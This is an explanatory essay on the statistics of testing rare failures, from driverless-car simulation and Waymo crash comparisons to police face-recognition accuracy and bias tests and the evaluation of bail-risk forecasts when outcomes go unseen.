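Fast computers have made very long simulated tests practical. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the weak points are then the test equipment and the *oracle*, the procedure that decides whether each answer is right.

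Even in simulation, rare failures can take a long time to appear. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on 1 in 100,000 of a driverless car's trips, and the car hits the pedestrian in a tenth of these cases. Testers who simulate ordinary trips will see about one such crash per million.

With *importance sampling*, testers make dangerous situations more common in simulation and then correct for the change. They might put the pedestrian into half of all simulated trips, which is 50,000 times the real frequency, and count each resulting crash as 1/50,000 of a crash. In 1,000 trips they would see about 50 crashes, which together count as 0.001 of a crash. Dividing by 1,000 trips gives the correct rate of one in a million, with a typical error of about 14 percent. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to be as precise.

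The correction is accurate only if the assumed frequency is. If pedestrians actually step out on 1 trip in 10,000, the estimate is ten times too low. Testers also learn little about situations they did not choose to exaggerate. Even if the other 500 trips all pass without a crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of only about 0.6 percent for the crash rate on ordinary trips.

*Adaptive stress testing* helps testers find dangerous situations they did not think of. A search algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. It scores each simulated run by how close it came to a failure and how probable the disturbances were, then uses the scores to choose the next disturbances. Over many runs, it learns to produce likely paths to a crash. Engineers can then fix the failures it finds, but the search does not estimate how often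 crashes happen. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction about such searches in general.

A simulator also leaves things out. Suppose a car crashes on one simulated trip in a million, but one real trip in 10,000 involves something the simulator does not represent, such as an unusual reflection, and the car crashes on a tenth of those trips. The omission adds one crash per 100,000 trips, ten times the simulated rate. Running more simulated trips would measure the simulated rate more precisely but would not reveal the missing crashes. Testers can look for such errors by repeating some simulated situations on a track or comparing simulated trips with recorded ones, but they have the fewest recordings of rare situations.

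Vin and colleagues divide a system into parts to draw stronger conclusions from a limited number of simulations. Their example is an emergency brake that uses the middle of three distance readings, from a camera, a radar and a laser sensor. If the makers of the radar and the laser guarantee their accuracy in certain conditions, the middle reading must be accurate there too, whatever the camera does. Engineers can prove this and use their simulations for the other conditions. This gave stronger results than testing the whole system with the same computing budget, but they depend on the manufacturers' guarantees.

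### When a trial counts for less than one

The rule of three assumes that trials are independent. A tester who checks a pedestrian detector on 100 video frames from each of 300 drives has 30,000 frames, but frames from one drive show much the same people in the same light. If the correlation between results within a drive is ρ, a common approximation for the equivalent number of independent trials is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of frames per drive. With a correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 600 independent ones, so a test with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of about 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 10,000. The seven false alerts from three volunteers in the National Physical Laboratory's test were similarly clustered.

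The test also has to resemble the conditions of use, because a system can do much worse in some conditions than it does on average. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) tested an object detector on photographs taken from cars and sorted the results by weather and light. Overall, the detector found 16,101 of 24,650 people, or 65 percent. It also found 65 percent on clear days, but 58 percent on rainy nights and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk.

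CUBICS keeps a separate estimate for each situation and updates it as results come in. With a neutral prior, the estimated detection rate is (successes + 1)/(trials + 2), which gives 25 percent for fog at dawn or dusk. A pessimistic prior gives 22 percent and an optimistic one 28 percent. On clear days, with 4,242 people, the choice of prior changes the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The overall estimate is an average of these estimates, weighted by how often each situation occurs.

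Herd and colleagues treat the fog result mainly as a reason for more testing or for restricting use, because 22 people is a small sample. That seems slightly too lenient. If the 22 results are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 45 percent, which is already far below the average. But several of the people may have appeared in the same photograph, which would weaken the evidence.

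Dividing up the conditions increases the number of trials needed. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, and showing a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 in each would take about 31 million trials without a failure. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping related situations to limit this growth. They also acknowledge that their method treats all misses as equally serious, assumes a constant failure rate within each situation, and cannot cover situations that nobody has thought of.

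A third assumption is that neither the system nor its pattern of use changes. Strigini makes this point about inferring safety from accident-free driving in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. Developers break this assumption whenever they update the software. If a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets a new version every four weeks, each version drives only 16 million miles. With no failures, that supports an upper limit of about one failure per 5 million miles. Earlier versions still provide some evidence, but how much depends on how similar they are, which is again a question of choosing a prior.

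Finally, test items must not appear in the training data. Suppose a network makes no errors on images it has trained on and errs on 5 percent of new ones. If nine-tenths of the test images were also in the training set, the measured error rate would be 0.5 percent. This overlap can happen by accident when an engineer shuffles the frames of a video before dividing them between training and testing, which puts nearly identical neighbouring frames in both sets. Keeping all the footage from one drive, or one city, in the same set prevents this.

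Reusing a test causes a milder version of the same problem. If a developer tests 20 unacceptable versions, each with an independent 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. The developer can guard against this by reserving a fresh test for the version they choose.

### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful case because human drivers crash often enough for the rate to be measured, and the largest operator publishes its mileage. In 2013, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven in the United States. The rule of three implies that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock of RAND published these estimates in 2016, when the most experienced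 developer had logged about 1.3 million miles.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, a robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same five areas and adjusts for where in each city its cars drive. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction |
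|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be chance, but they might still come from an unfair comparison. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because it assumes that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction.

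The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by about as much as injury crashes. This answers the objection well for injuries in general, but empty cars could still have some effect on the number of serious injuries.

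An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Researchers read descriptions of the crashes and counted only those that a person would normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, according to Carrier Management (2026). Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the reduction ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco, but that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was slightly higher than the human rate, based on a small sample.

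The advantage also depends on the type of crash. In Waymo's own data, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all US companies that file crash reports. It finds its approach consistent with earlier Waymo results on intersection and single-vehicle crashes, but it cannot show how often the cars crash because it does not use mileage.

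The evidence is therefore strong for injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes on city streets. It does not cover freeways, which Waymo leaves out because it has driven few miles on them, or snow, which is rare in its five areas. The totals also pool many software versions, so they describe the service over time better than the current version. Some local samples are still small. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1.9, but average drivers would have a 15 percent chance of having none.

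Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone, and it counts them together with serious injuries. The 275 million miles in the RAND estimate would be enough only if nobody died, including in crashes that other drivers caused. If the cars' death rate were half the 2024 US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a test would need roughly 1.7 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier in 2026, that would take about eight years.

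## Testing police face recognition

When a face search misses a suspect who is in the database, usually nobody notices, so testers have to run searches for people whose identity they already know. The National Physical Laboratory has done this for the algorithm that searches Britain's national police database, its planned replacement and a live system.

### How a face search works

A search starts with a *probe image*, a photograph of the person the police want to identify. The software locates the face and eyes, and a neural network turns the face into a *template*, a list of numbers. The network's developers trained it so that two photographs of the same person produce similar templates and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones. The software compares the probe's template with the stored template of every *reference image* in the database and gives each pair a similarity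 score. It returns the highest-scoring reference images as a *candidate list*. The police can limit the length of this list and set a match threshold that excludes images with low scores.

Suppose the two best scores in a search are 0.86 and 0.83, and the second belongs to the right person. With a threshold of 0.8, an officer sees both candidates and may pick the right one. With a threshold of 0.85, the officer sees only the wrong one, and with a threshold of 0.9, the officer sees no one. If the person had not been in the database, an empty list would have been the correct result. The software can't determine whether the person is in the database, so a higher threshold prevents some false matches but also misses some true ones.

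The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition algorithms from many companies. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) distinguishes investigation, which uses a match-score threshold of zero, from identification, which uses a higher one. With a threshold of zero, every search returns a list of candidates, even if the person isn't in the database. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore 100 percent by definition, and the examiner must reject all the false matches.

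In a retrospective search, made after an event, a false match makes a suspect of someone in the database who may have been nowhere near the crime. In a live search, the person at risk is instead a passer-by, whom an officer may stop. Live watchlists are also much shorter than the national database.

### The test of the Cognitec algorithm

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of version 5.5 of Cognitec's software, which police use for retrospective searches. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. It added one photograph of each volunteer to a database of about 180,000 real custody images, divided equally among Asian, Black and white men and women.

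The volunteers' other photographs provided 3,513 searches with a true match in the database. To run searches without a true match, the laboratory removed the volunteer's own reference image and searched again. It could also use the 401 reference photographs as probes in these searches, which brought their number to 3,914.

With no threshold, the algorithm ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches and second in two more. It could not process the remaining photograph. Errors become visible once a threshold applies, because the test then also counts searches for people who are not in the database.

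| Threshold | TPIR | FPIR, everyone | FPIR, white | FPIR, Asian | FPIR, Black | FPIR, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

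Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 lets the system find another 7 of every 100 people who are in the database. Lowering it further to 0.7 adds less than one per 100 and makes false positives twelve times as common.

### Differences between groups

The groups differ because the algorithm tends to give two different Black women a higher similarity score than two different white men, so a single threshold lets through more false matches for Black women. Ethnicity alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the FPIR for Black men at a threshold of 0.8 was 0.4 percent. The rate was also higher for people in their twenties (5.2 percent) than for those over 41 (0.1 percent).

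Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, reported that Black women got false positives almost 100 times as often as white women at certain settings. That ratio comes from the 0.8 threshold and is very imprecise because the standard error for white subjects is as large as the rate itself, as happens when all the false positives come from one person. The ratio is 12 at a threshold of 0.75 and 5 at 0.7. However, the gap between the groups is far too large to be due to chance.

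A high threshold creates a different imbalance. At 0.9 nobody got a false positive, but the algorithm found 98 percent of Asian subjects, 91 percent of white subjects and 87 percent of Black subjects. Black men had the lowest rate, 83 percent. The National Physical Laboratory gives misses little weight in judging fairness because they don't harm the suspect, though the suspect's victims might give them more weight.

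The mix of people the police search for also affects who appears on candidate lists, because most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the probe image. The laboratory recalculated its results to match the mix of people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.7, the share of searches with a false candidate fell from 34 to 13 percent, and the share of top false candidates who were Black women fell from 37 to 9 percent. The laboratory concluded that the mix of probes can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but Black women make up only 1 percent of the arrests it used, so their share of top false candidates is still about nine times their share of arrests. White men make up 69 percent of the arrests and 29 percent of the false candidates.

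### A better algorithm on the same photographs

The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia for a new national service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and custody images. Idemia's scores are on a different scale from Cognitec's, so their thresholds are not comparable. Every true match scored at least 3,981, and no false match scored above 3,051. Any threshold between the two gave a TPIR of 100 percent and an FPIR of zero.

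The laboratory considers the algorithm equitable at those settings because the test produced no errors that could differ between groups. To check for differences that those settings might hide, it also tried thresholds deliberately set too low or too high. At a threshold that gave an overall FPIR of 2 percent, the rate was 3.8 percent for Black women and 1.1 percent for white women. Cognitec's rates were 9.9 and 0.1 percent at a similar overall FPIR, so the gap is now much smaller but may not have disappeared.

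*Police* (Jones, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, states that the new algorithm can run at settings with "no statistically significant bias". This is a weaker claim than no bias. At an overall false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 5 percent, the rate was 9.1 percent for Black women and 3.2 percent for white women, but the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. The test included only 60 Black women, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance.

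The contrast between the two products is consistent with an older, large NIST study of demographic differences, described in Biometric Update's *NIST report tackles issue of ‘bias’ in facial biometrics*. The study found significantly worse accuracy for women and people with darker skin in some algorithms but not all. The size of the gap depends on the product and even the version. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec says that later versions are more accurate and much less biased. The police database was still using version 5.5 when the current one was 5.9.

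### The live test

For its March 2026 test of Corsight's live system, the National Physical Laboratory used video from five real police deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. Volunteers walked past the cameras among the public, about ten times each, and staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge to record every pass. The laboratory later ran the Corsight algorithm on the recordings and ignored alerts about members of the public, whose identities it did not know.

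Raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halved its false positive identification rate. As the threshold rose from 45 to 63, false alerts fell from 48 to none, and the true positive identification rate fell from 94 to 83 percent. The live system missed far more people than either retrospective algorithm did at its best setting, which is unsurprising because it had to identify people walking through a crowd.

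Location affected the TPIR slightly more than the volunteers' ethnicity, sex or age did. At a threshold of 55, the system recognised 84 percent of volunteers' passes on one day in Oxford Street and 93 percent on another at Piccadilly Circus. All five test days were bright and sunny, so the test did not measure how the system performs in rain or at night.

Watchlist size can determine whether a difference between groups matters in practice. At a threshold of 50, the laboratory judged the system equitable with a watchlist of 1,800 images but not with one of 18,000. Black women were still the most likely to trigger a false alert with the smaller watchlist, but their expected rate fell to about 1 in 3,700.

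Police forces choose their own settings for live face recognition. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64 and Essex Police has used 55. The numbers are on different scales, so they don't show which force is stricter.

### What "no false positives" supports

Cognitec produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.9, but its FPIR could still be above zero. By the rule of three, 3,914 independent searches without a false positive support an upper limit of about 0.08 percent, or 1 in 1,300.

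But the searches were not independent, because each volunteer supplied about ten photographs. If all of a volunteer's searches gave the same result, the test would amount to 401 trials and the limit would be about 0.75 percent.

The laboratory's own figures give an estimate between these extremes. If the 3,914 searches had been independent, an FPIR of 2.7 percent at a threshold of 0.8 would have a standard error of 0.26 percentage points. The laboratory averaged the results for each volunteer first and found a standard error of 0.5 points. Because standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of trials, the 3,914 searches were equivalent to only about 1,000 independent ones. If results cluster by volunteer to a similar degree at a threshold of 0.9, the upper limit on the FPIR there is about 0.3 percent.

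The evidence for a single group is even weaker. The 60 Black women account for about 590 searches, so a result with no errors supports an upper limit on the error rate of between 0.5 and 5 percent, depending on how similar each woman's results are to one another. Recruiting more women would narrow this range more effectively than taking more photographs of the same ones.

### From 180,000 images to 19 million

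The police database has about 19 million images, roughly 106 times as many as the test used. The laboratory's rule that the false positive identification rate (FPIR) grows in proportion to watchlist size holds only while FPIR is small. At a threshold of 0.85, the rule would raise the test's FPIR of 0.2 percent to about 21 percent for the police database. At 0.8, it would raise the test's 2.7 percent to 285 percent, which is impossible.

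The rule fails because it counts false matches, while FPIR counts searches with at least one. A second false match in the same search does not raise the FPIR. If every group of 180,000 images has an independent chance *p* of producing a false match, the chance that *c* such groups produce at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᶜ.

When *cp* is 10 percent, this formula gives 9.5 percent, so the simple rule is good enough. When *cp* is 50 percent, the formula gives 39 percent, so the rule's estimate is already much too high. For the national database, the formula gives about 19 percent at a threshold of 0.85 and 94 percent at 0.8.

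Even the clean result at 0.9 is much less reassuring at this scale. The most favourable upper limit on the FPIR, 0.08 percent on the test database, would become about 8 percent on the national one. The upper limit that allows for clustering would rise from 0.3 percent to about 26 percent. The true rate may be far lower, but the test can't show that it is.

These estimates wrongly assume that the extra images resemble those in the test. The test database had 30,000 images from each of the six groups. If the national database has the same mix as the arrests the laboratory used, it holds about 190,000 images of Black women (six times as many as the test) and about 13 million of white men (over 400 times as many). False matches for white men would then increase much more than those for Black women, and the gap between them could shrink or even reverse. The test results can't show whether this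 would happen, because they include no false positives for white men at 0.8 and so provide no count to scale up.

Some evidence suggests that the formula predicts too many false matches. The government's *Summary* of the Cognitec test states that the algorithm finds the true match in over 99 percent of searches at the police's setting. In the laboratory's results, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the formula predicts a false candidate in nearly every search of the national database. But according to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, only 56 percent of searches produced any potential match. The difference may arise because false matches cluster around certain faces, so a larger database mostly adds false matches to searches that already have one, or because poor probe images get low scores against everyone. The 56 percent might also count only the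 matches that remained after an officer looked at them.

Idemia's algorithm leaves the police more room to raise the threshold. In the test, its FPIR halved with about every 145-point increase in the threshold from 1,860 to 2,343. If that pattern continues, a database 106 times as large would need a threshold about 980 points higher for the same FPIR. The highest false score would rise from 3,051 to about 4,030, just above the lowest true score of 3,981, so no threshold would separate all the true matches from all the false ones. But the police could raise the threshold to 6,040 and still find 99 percent of true matches. The algorithm would therefore probably do very well on the national database, at least with photographs as good as the laboratory's.

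### What the tests leave out

The volunteers' photographs were better than most police probe images. They had about 200 pixels between the eyes, with the whole face visible and in focus, and staff retook any phone picture that was blurred or in which the volunteer's eyes were closed. Police often have to use whatever a security camera or doorbell recorded. A blurred face usually gets a lower score against its true match, so a threshold that misses 1 percent of people in the test may miss many more in practice. The National Physical Laboratory acknowledges that the threshold may need adjusting for image quality.

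In 28 cases with odd results, the staff also corrected the search by marking the position of the eyes by hand, and sometimes ran it again. Some of these photographs had a small second face in the background, which had caused a false recognition. Police users can make the same correction, but they may not know they need to. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, says that inspectors found users uploading blurred images and images with several faces.

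Reference images can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of custody images taken between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. A search may be unable to find a person whose only image in the database is one of these, and a TPIR measured with good reference photographs does not count that failure. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review* found that about 98 percent of Police Scotland's searches produced no potential match. Of 3,813 searches of the national database, 57 produced a match or lead. Many of the people searched for may never have been in custody, so the 98 percent is not the algorithm's miss rate. It does show that the laboratory's TPIR of 99 percent is a very poor guide to how often a search helps an investigation.

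The laboratory did not test the officers who review the candidates. They may reject most false matches, but they can't recover a true match that fell below the threshold, because they never see it.

A better test would use old cases where other evidence, such as fingerprints, later identified the person in the picture. The police could rerun those searches with the original images and record the score of the true match. These cases would not be perfectly representative, because the police never solve some of the hardest cases, but their images would be much closer to those officers submit.

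### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

British police chiefs have had to choose between misses and false matches. The laboratory shared its first findings on the Cognitec algorithm with the Home Office in March 2024, according to a second written answer by Jones. Police chiefs learned of the bias that September, Wilding and Boffey report, and the National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The council reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The government published the findings in December 2025.

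According to the council's documents, the higher threshold cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56 to 14 percent. At 25,000 searches a month, this would be about 10,500 fewer searches with a potential match. The documents describe "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". But the figures don't separate true matches from false ones, so it's unclear from them how many useful leads the police lost.

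Suppose the two thresholds were 0.8 and 0.9, and the images were as good as the laboratory's. Raising the threshold would then have removed only about 7 percent of the true matches. If the 14 potential matches that remained in every 100 searches were all true, there would have been about 15 true matches and 41 false ones before the change, so officers would have lost one true lead and avoided 41 false ones. With blurred images, many true matches might score between 0.8 and 0.9, and most of the 42 lost leads could have been real. The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police use now, so outsiders can't look up even the laboratory's estimate for it.

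Jones defends the arrangement as a balance between fairness and the "operational imperative to find true matches". One chief constable sets the threshold for all forces, and the Home Office gives no guidance on setting it. Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience is "a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights". Finding a rapist is more than a convenience, and a threshold that misses suspects also harms people. But before reversing the change, the council could have measured how many true matches the higher threshold lost. There is no sign in the published figures that it did.

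A more accurate algorithm would make the choice easier. On the laboratory's photographs, avoiding false positives means missing 8 percent of people with Cognitec's algorithm and none with Idemia's. The government's *Summary* of the Idemia test says that the new service's settings will be based on the laboratory's results and other evidence, and that its accuracy and fairness will be monitored in use. In March 2026, Jones said that police would test the new service in the coming months before deciding whether to roll it out. That trial could supply the data missing from the laboratory's test if the police record the scores of true and false matches separately for each group.

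## Testing forecasts when the outcome is never seen

The National Physical Laboratory could score every face search because it knew who was in each photograph. Crime forecasts often can't be checked this way, because nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The labels are the recorded outcomes, and they are selective because earlier human decisions determine which cases have one.

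This happens in lending as well as in courts. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes working for a company that wanted software to assess small loans. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment record showed which decision was right. There was no such record for loans that an officer had refused and the software would have approved, because those loans were never made.

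### Why the record misleads

Suppose 200 defendants have identical files and a system gives each a 30 percent chance of reoffending. Judges also see things in court that are not in the file. They release the 100 defendants who seem more reliable, of whom 10 reoffend, and jail the other 100, of whom 50 would have reoffended if released. The forecast was right, since 60 of the 200 would have reoffended if all had been released, but it looks three times too high because the data cover only the defendants who were released. A developer who lowered the forecast to 10 percent to match those data would make it less accurate.

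Published accuracy figures for risk tools seldom account well for outcomes that are never seen. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research and find that researchers validating these tools often pay too little attention to how outcomes were recorded. In one set of studies of tools used before trial, the chance that a tool ranked a reoffender above a non-reoffender ranged from 64 to 73 percent. Very few studies report whether the predicted probabilities match the actual rates.

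Even for people who are free, the record usually shows arrests rather than crimes. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts reoffend, and the police catch 40 in the district they patrol heavily and 20 in the other. A system that forecasts arrests perfectly will rate people in the first district as twice as risky, and a test against arrest records will confirm those ratings.

Acting on a forecast can also change the outcome. Police in England and Wales have to predict which domestic abuse cases will lead to serious further abuse. If 40 of 100 victims rated as high risk would be attacked again without protection, and protection prevents half of those attacks, the record shows only 20. More effective protection therefore makes the forecast look less accurate. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier, 2026) corrects for this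 and still finds that the officers predicted poorly, in some cases worse than chance. A learned system might easily beat them, but testing that would require the same correction.

### What the visible outcomes can settle

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 105 of the 700 reoffend. A learned system would also release 700, but not all the same people.

| Decision | People | Reoffended |
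|---|---|---|
| Judges and system both release | 600 | 45 |
| Judges release, system jails | 100 | 60 |
| Judges jail, system releases | 100 | unknown |
| Judges and system both jail | 200 | not needed |

The judges' reoffending rate is 105 in 700, or 15 percent. The system's rate depends on how many of the 100 people it would release but the judges jailed would reoffend. If none would, its rate is 45 in 700, or 6.4 percent. If all would, its rate is 145 in 700, or 20.7 percent. The system does better than the judges only if fewer than 60 of the 100 would reoffend.

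D'Amour calls such people the ambiguous set. The smaller this set is, the more the existing records can show, so a system stricter than the judges is much easier to test than a more lenient one. If this system jailed 100 of the people whom judges released, and released nobody whom they jailed, the records would include every outcome needed for the comparison.

Missing outcomes can be filled in from similar people who were released, but *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method of doing so depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The system's 600 shared releases had a reoffending rate of 7.5 percent, and at that rate only seven or eight of the 100 people the judges jailed would reoffend. But the judges jailed them for some reason, so their rate may be different. For some defendants, there is no similar released person to compare with.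 *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that standard corrections require every kind of person to have some real chance of release, while the law may make some offenders ineligible for bail.

How much the judges' reasons matter depends on whether they help predict the outcome. A judge may notice a gang tattoo, which is informative, or may just be tired. Grogger and colleagues found that more skilled police officers improved their predictions by using information from outside the standard questionnaire, while less skilled officers used it in ways that made their predictions worse.

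### Using differences between judges

Some judges release far more people than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, the judges' caseloads are comparable, so a lenient judge's caseload shows what happens to people whom a stricter judge would have jailed.

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a test called *contraction*, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, while a stricter judge releases 700 of another 1,000, and 105 of those 700 reoffend. The tester ranks the lenient judge's 900 by the system's forecasts and removes the 200 with the highest forecast risk. The remaining 700 were all released, so their outcomes are on record and the tester does not have to guess any. If 84 of them reoffended, the system's selection led to 20 percent fewer reoffenders than the stricter judge's at the same release rate.

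The 84 results from the decisions of both the lenient judge and the system, because the judge had already jailed 100 people, some of whom the system might have released by mistake. Contraction also can't test a system that would release more people than the most lenient judge does. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), the method showed that algorithms can outperform some judges, a weaker result than outperforming judges in general.

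The best-known estimate of the possible gains is from Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They trained a model on bail cases from New York City, where the main outcome was failure to appear in court. In their simulation, releasing defendants in order of predicted risk either cut failures to appear by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without increasing failures to appear.

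Those figures use estimated outcomes for jailed defendants whom the model would release, based on released defendants with similar records. The team therefore also ran a contraction test, starting from the caseloads of the most lenient fifth of judges, and the model's choices of whom to jail were still better than those of the stricter judges. The gain is therefore hard to explain entirely by things that judges saw and the model did not, though its direction is more certain than the exact percentages.

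Courts have mostly not adopted anything like this model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one risk tool in use that relied on advanced machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Most others are older formulas that add up weighted factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also report mixed results from comparisons between algorithms and judges in general.

### How far the assumptions hold

Comparing judges works only if they get similar cases and affect outcomes only by releasing or jailing people. A tester can check the first condition by comparing the ages, charges and criminal records of each judge's defendants. The second is harder to check, because judges also decide how much bail to set and what conditions to attach. If lenient judges also impose less supervision, the people they release may reoffend more for that reason.

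Researchers have often also assumed that all judges rank defendants in the same order of risk and differ only in the level of risk at which they refuse release. Kolesár, Montiel Olea and Roth (2025), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments*, say that statistical tests frequently reject this assumption. They show that the assumption isn't needed to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone, and that adding it would not make the estimate more precise.

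Two invented judges illustrate the method. Judge A releases 90 percent of defendants, and 30 percent of the whole caseload misbehave after release. If A had released everyone, between 30 and 40 percent would have misbehaved. Judge B releases 80 percent, and 33 percent of the whole caseload misbehave, so the range for B is 33 to 53 percent. Since the two caseloads are comparable, the true figure must lie in both ranges, between 33 and 40 percent.

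Kolesár and colleagues applied this to nearly 600,000 New York cases from 2008 to 2013, counting a missed court appearance or an arrest for a new crime as misconduct. Judges released about 70 percent of Black defendants, and 33 percent of those released committed misconduct. Of the Black defendants whom judges detained, between 31 and 68 percent would have committed misconduct if released. For detained white defendants, the range was 32 to 79 percent. Allowing for sampling error widens both ranges.

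If the 100 unseen people in the worked example resembled New York's detained Black defendants, between 31 and 68 would reoffend. The break-even point of 60 lies inside that range, so even this large dataset would not settle whether the system was better. The 100 are probably less likely to reoffend than the average detained person, because the system picked them as low risk. But this inference relies on the system's own forecasts, which the test is supposed to check.

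The data support even weaker conclusions if judges keep their discretion. Kolesár and colleagues considered a quota that would make the stricter 90 percent of judges release as many people as the most lenient 10 percent. Using random assignment alone, they found that the misconduct rate among the extra Black defendants released could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, because the stricter judges might choose people whom no judge had released before. Assuming a limit on how often judges disagree about whom to release narrowed the range to 45 to 58 percent. They based that limit on panels of appeal judges in São Paulo, who may well agree more often or less often than New York bail judges working alone.

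Sometimes the missing outcomes can be observed later. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* tested its forecasts on people who had been denied parole and were released when their sentences ended. It estimated that the parole board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate. Using observed outcomes is much better than guessing them, but these people were older and had spent longer in prison than if they had been paroled, so they may have behaved differently.

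### What a randomised trial adds

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the bail hearings in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score based on age and about eight facts about criminal history. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed about 1,900 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024). They define an error as either releasing someone who then reoffends or imposing cash bail on someone who would not have reoffended. Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but a randomised trial can still show whether seeing the score leads judges to make more or fewer errors in total.

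Suppose each half of a trial has 1,000 defendants, of whom an unknown number *q* would reoffend if released. Without the score, judges release 700, of whom 105 reoffend, and detain 300. The other *q* − 105 would-be reoffenders are among those detained, so judges detain 300 − (*q* − 105) people needlessly. Adding the 105 mistaken releases gives 510 − *q* errors. With the score, judges release 720, of whom 100 reoffend, and detain 280, which gives 480 − *q* errors. Random assignment makes *q* about the same in both halves, so it cancels in the subtraction, and the score prevents about 30 errors.

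In the trial, the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. The PSA's recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge, at least in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

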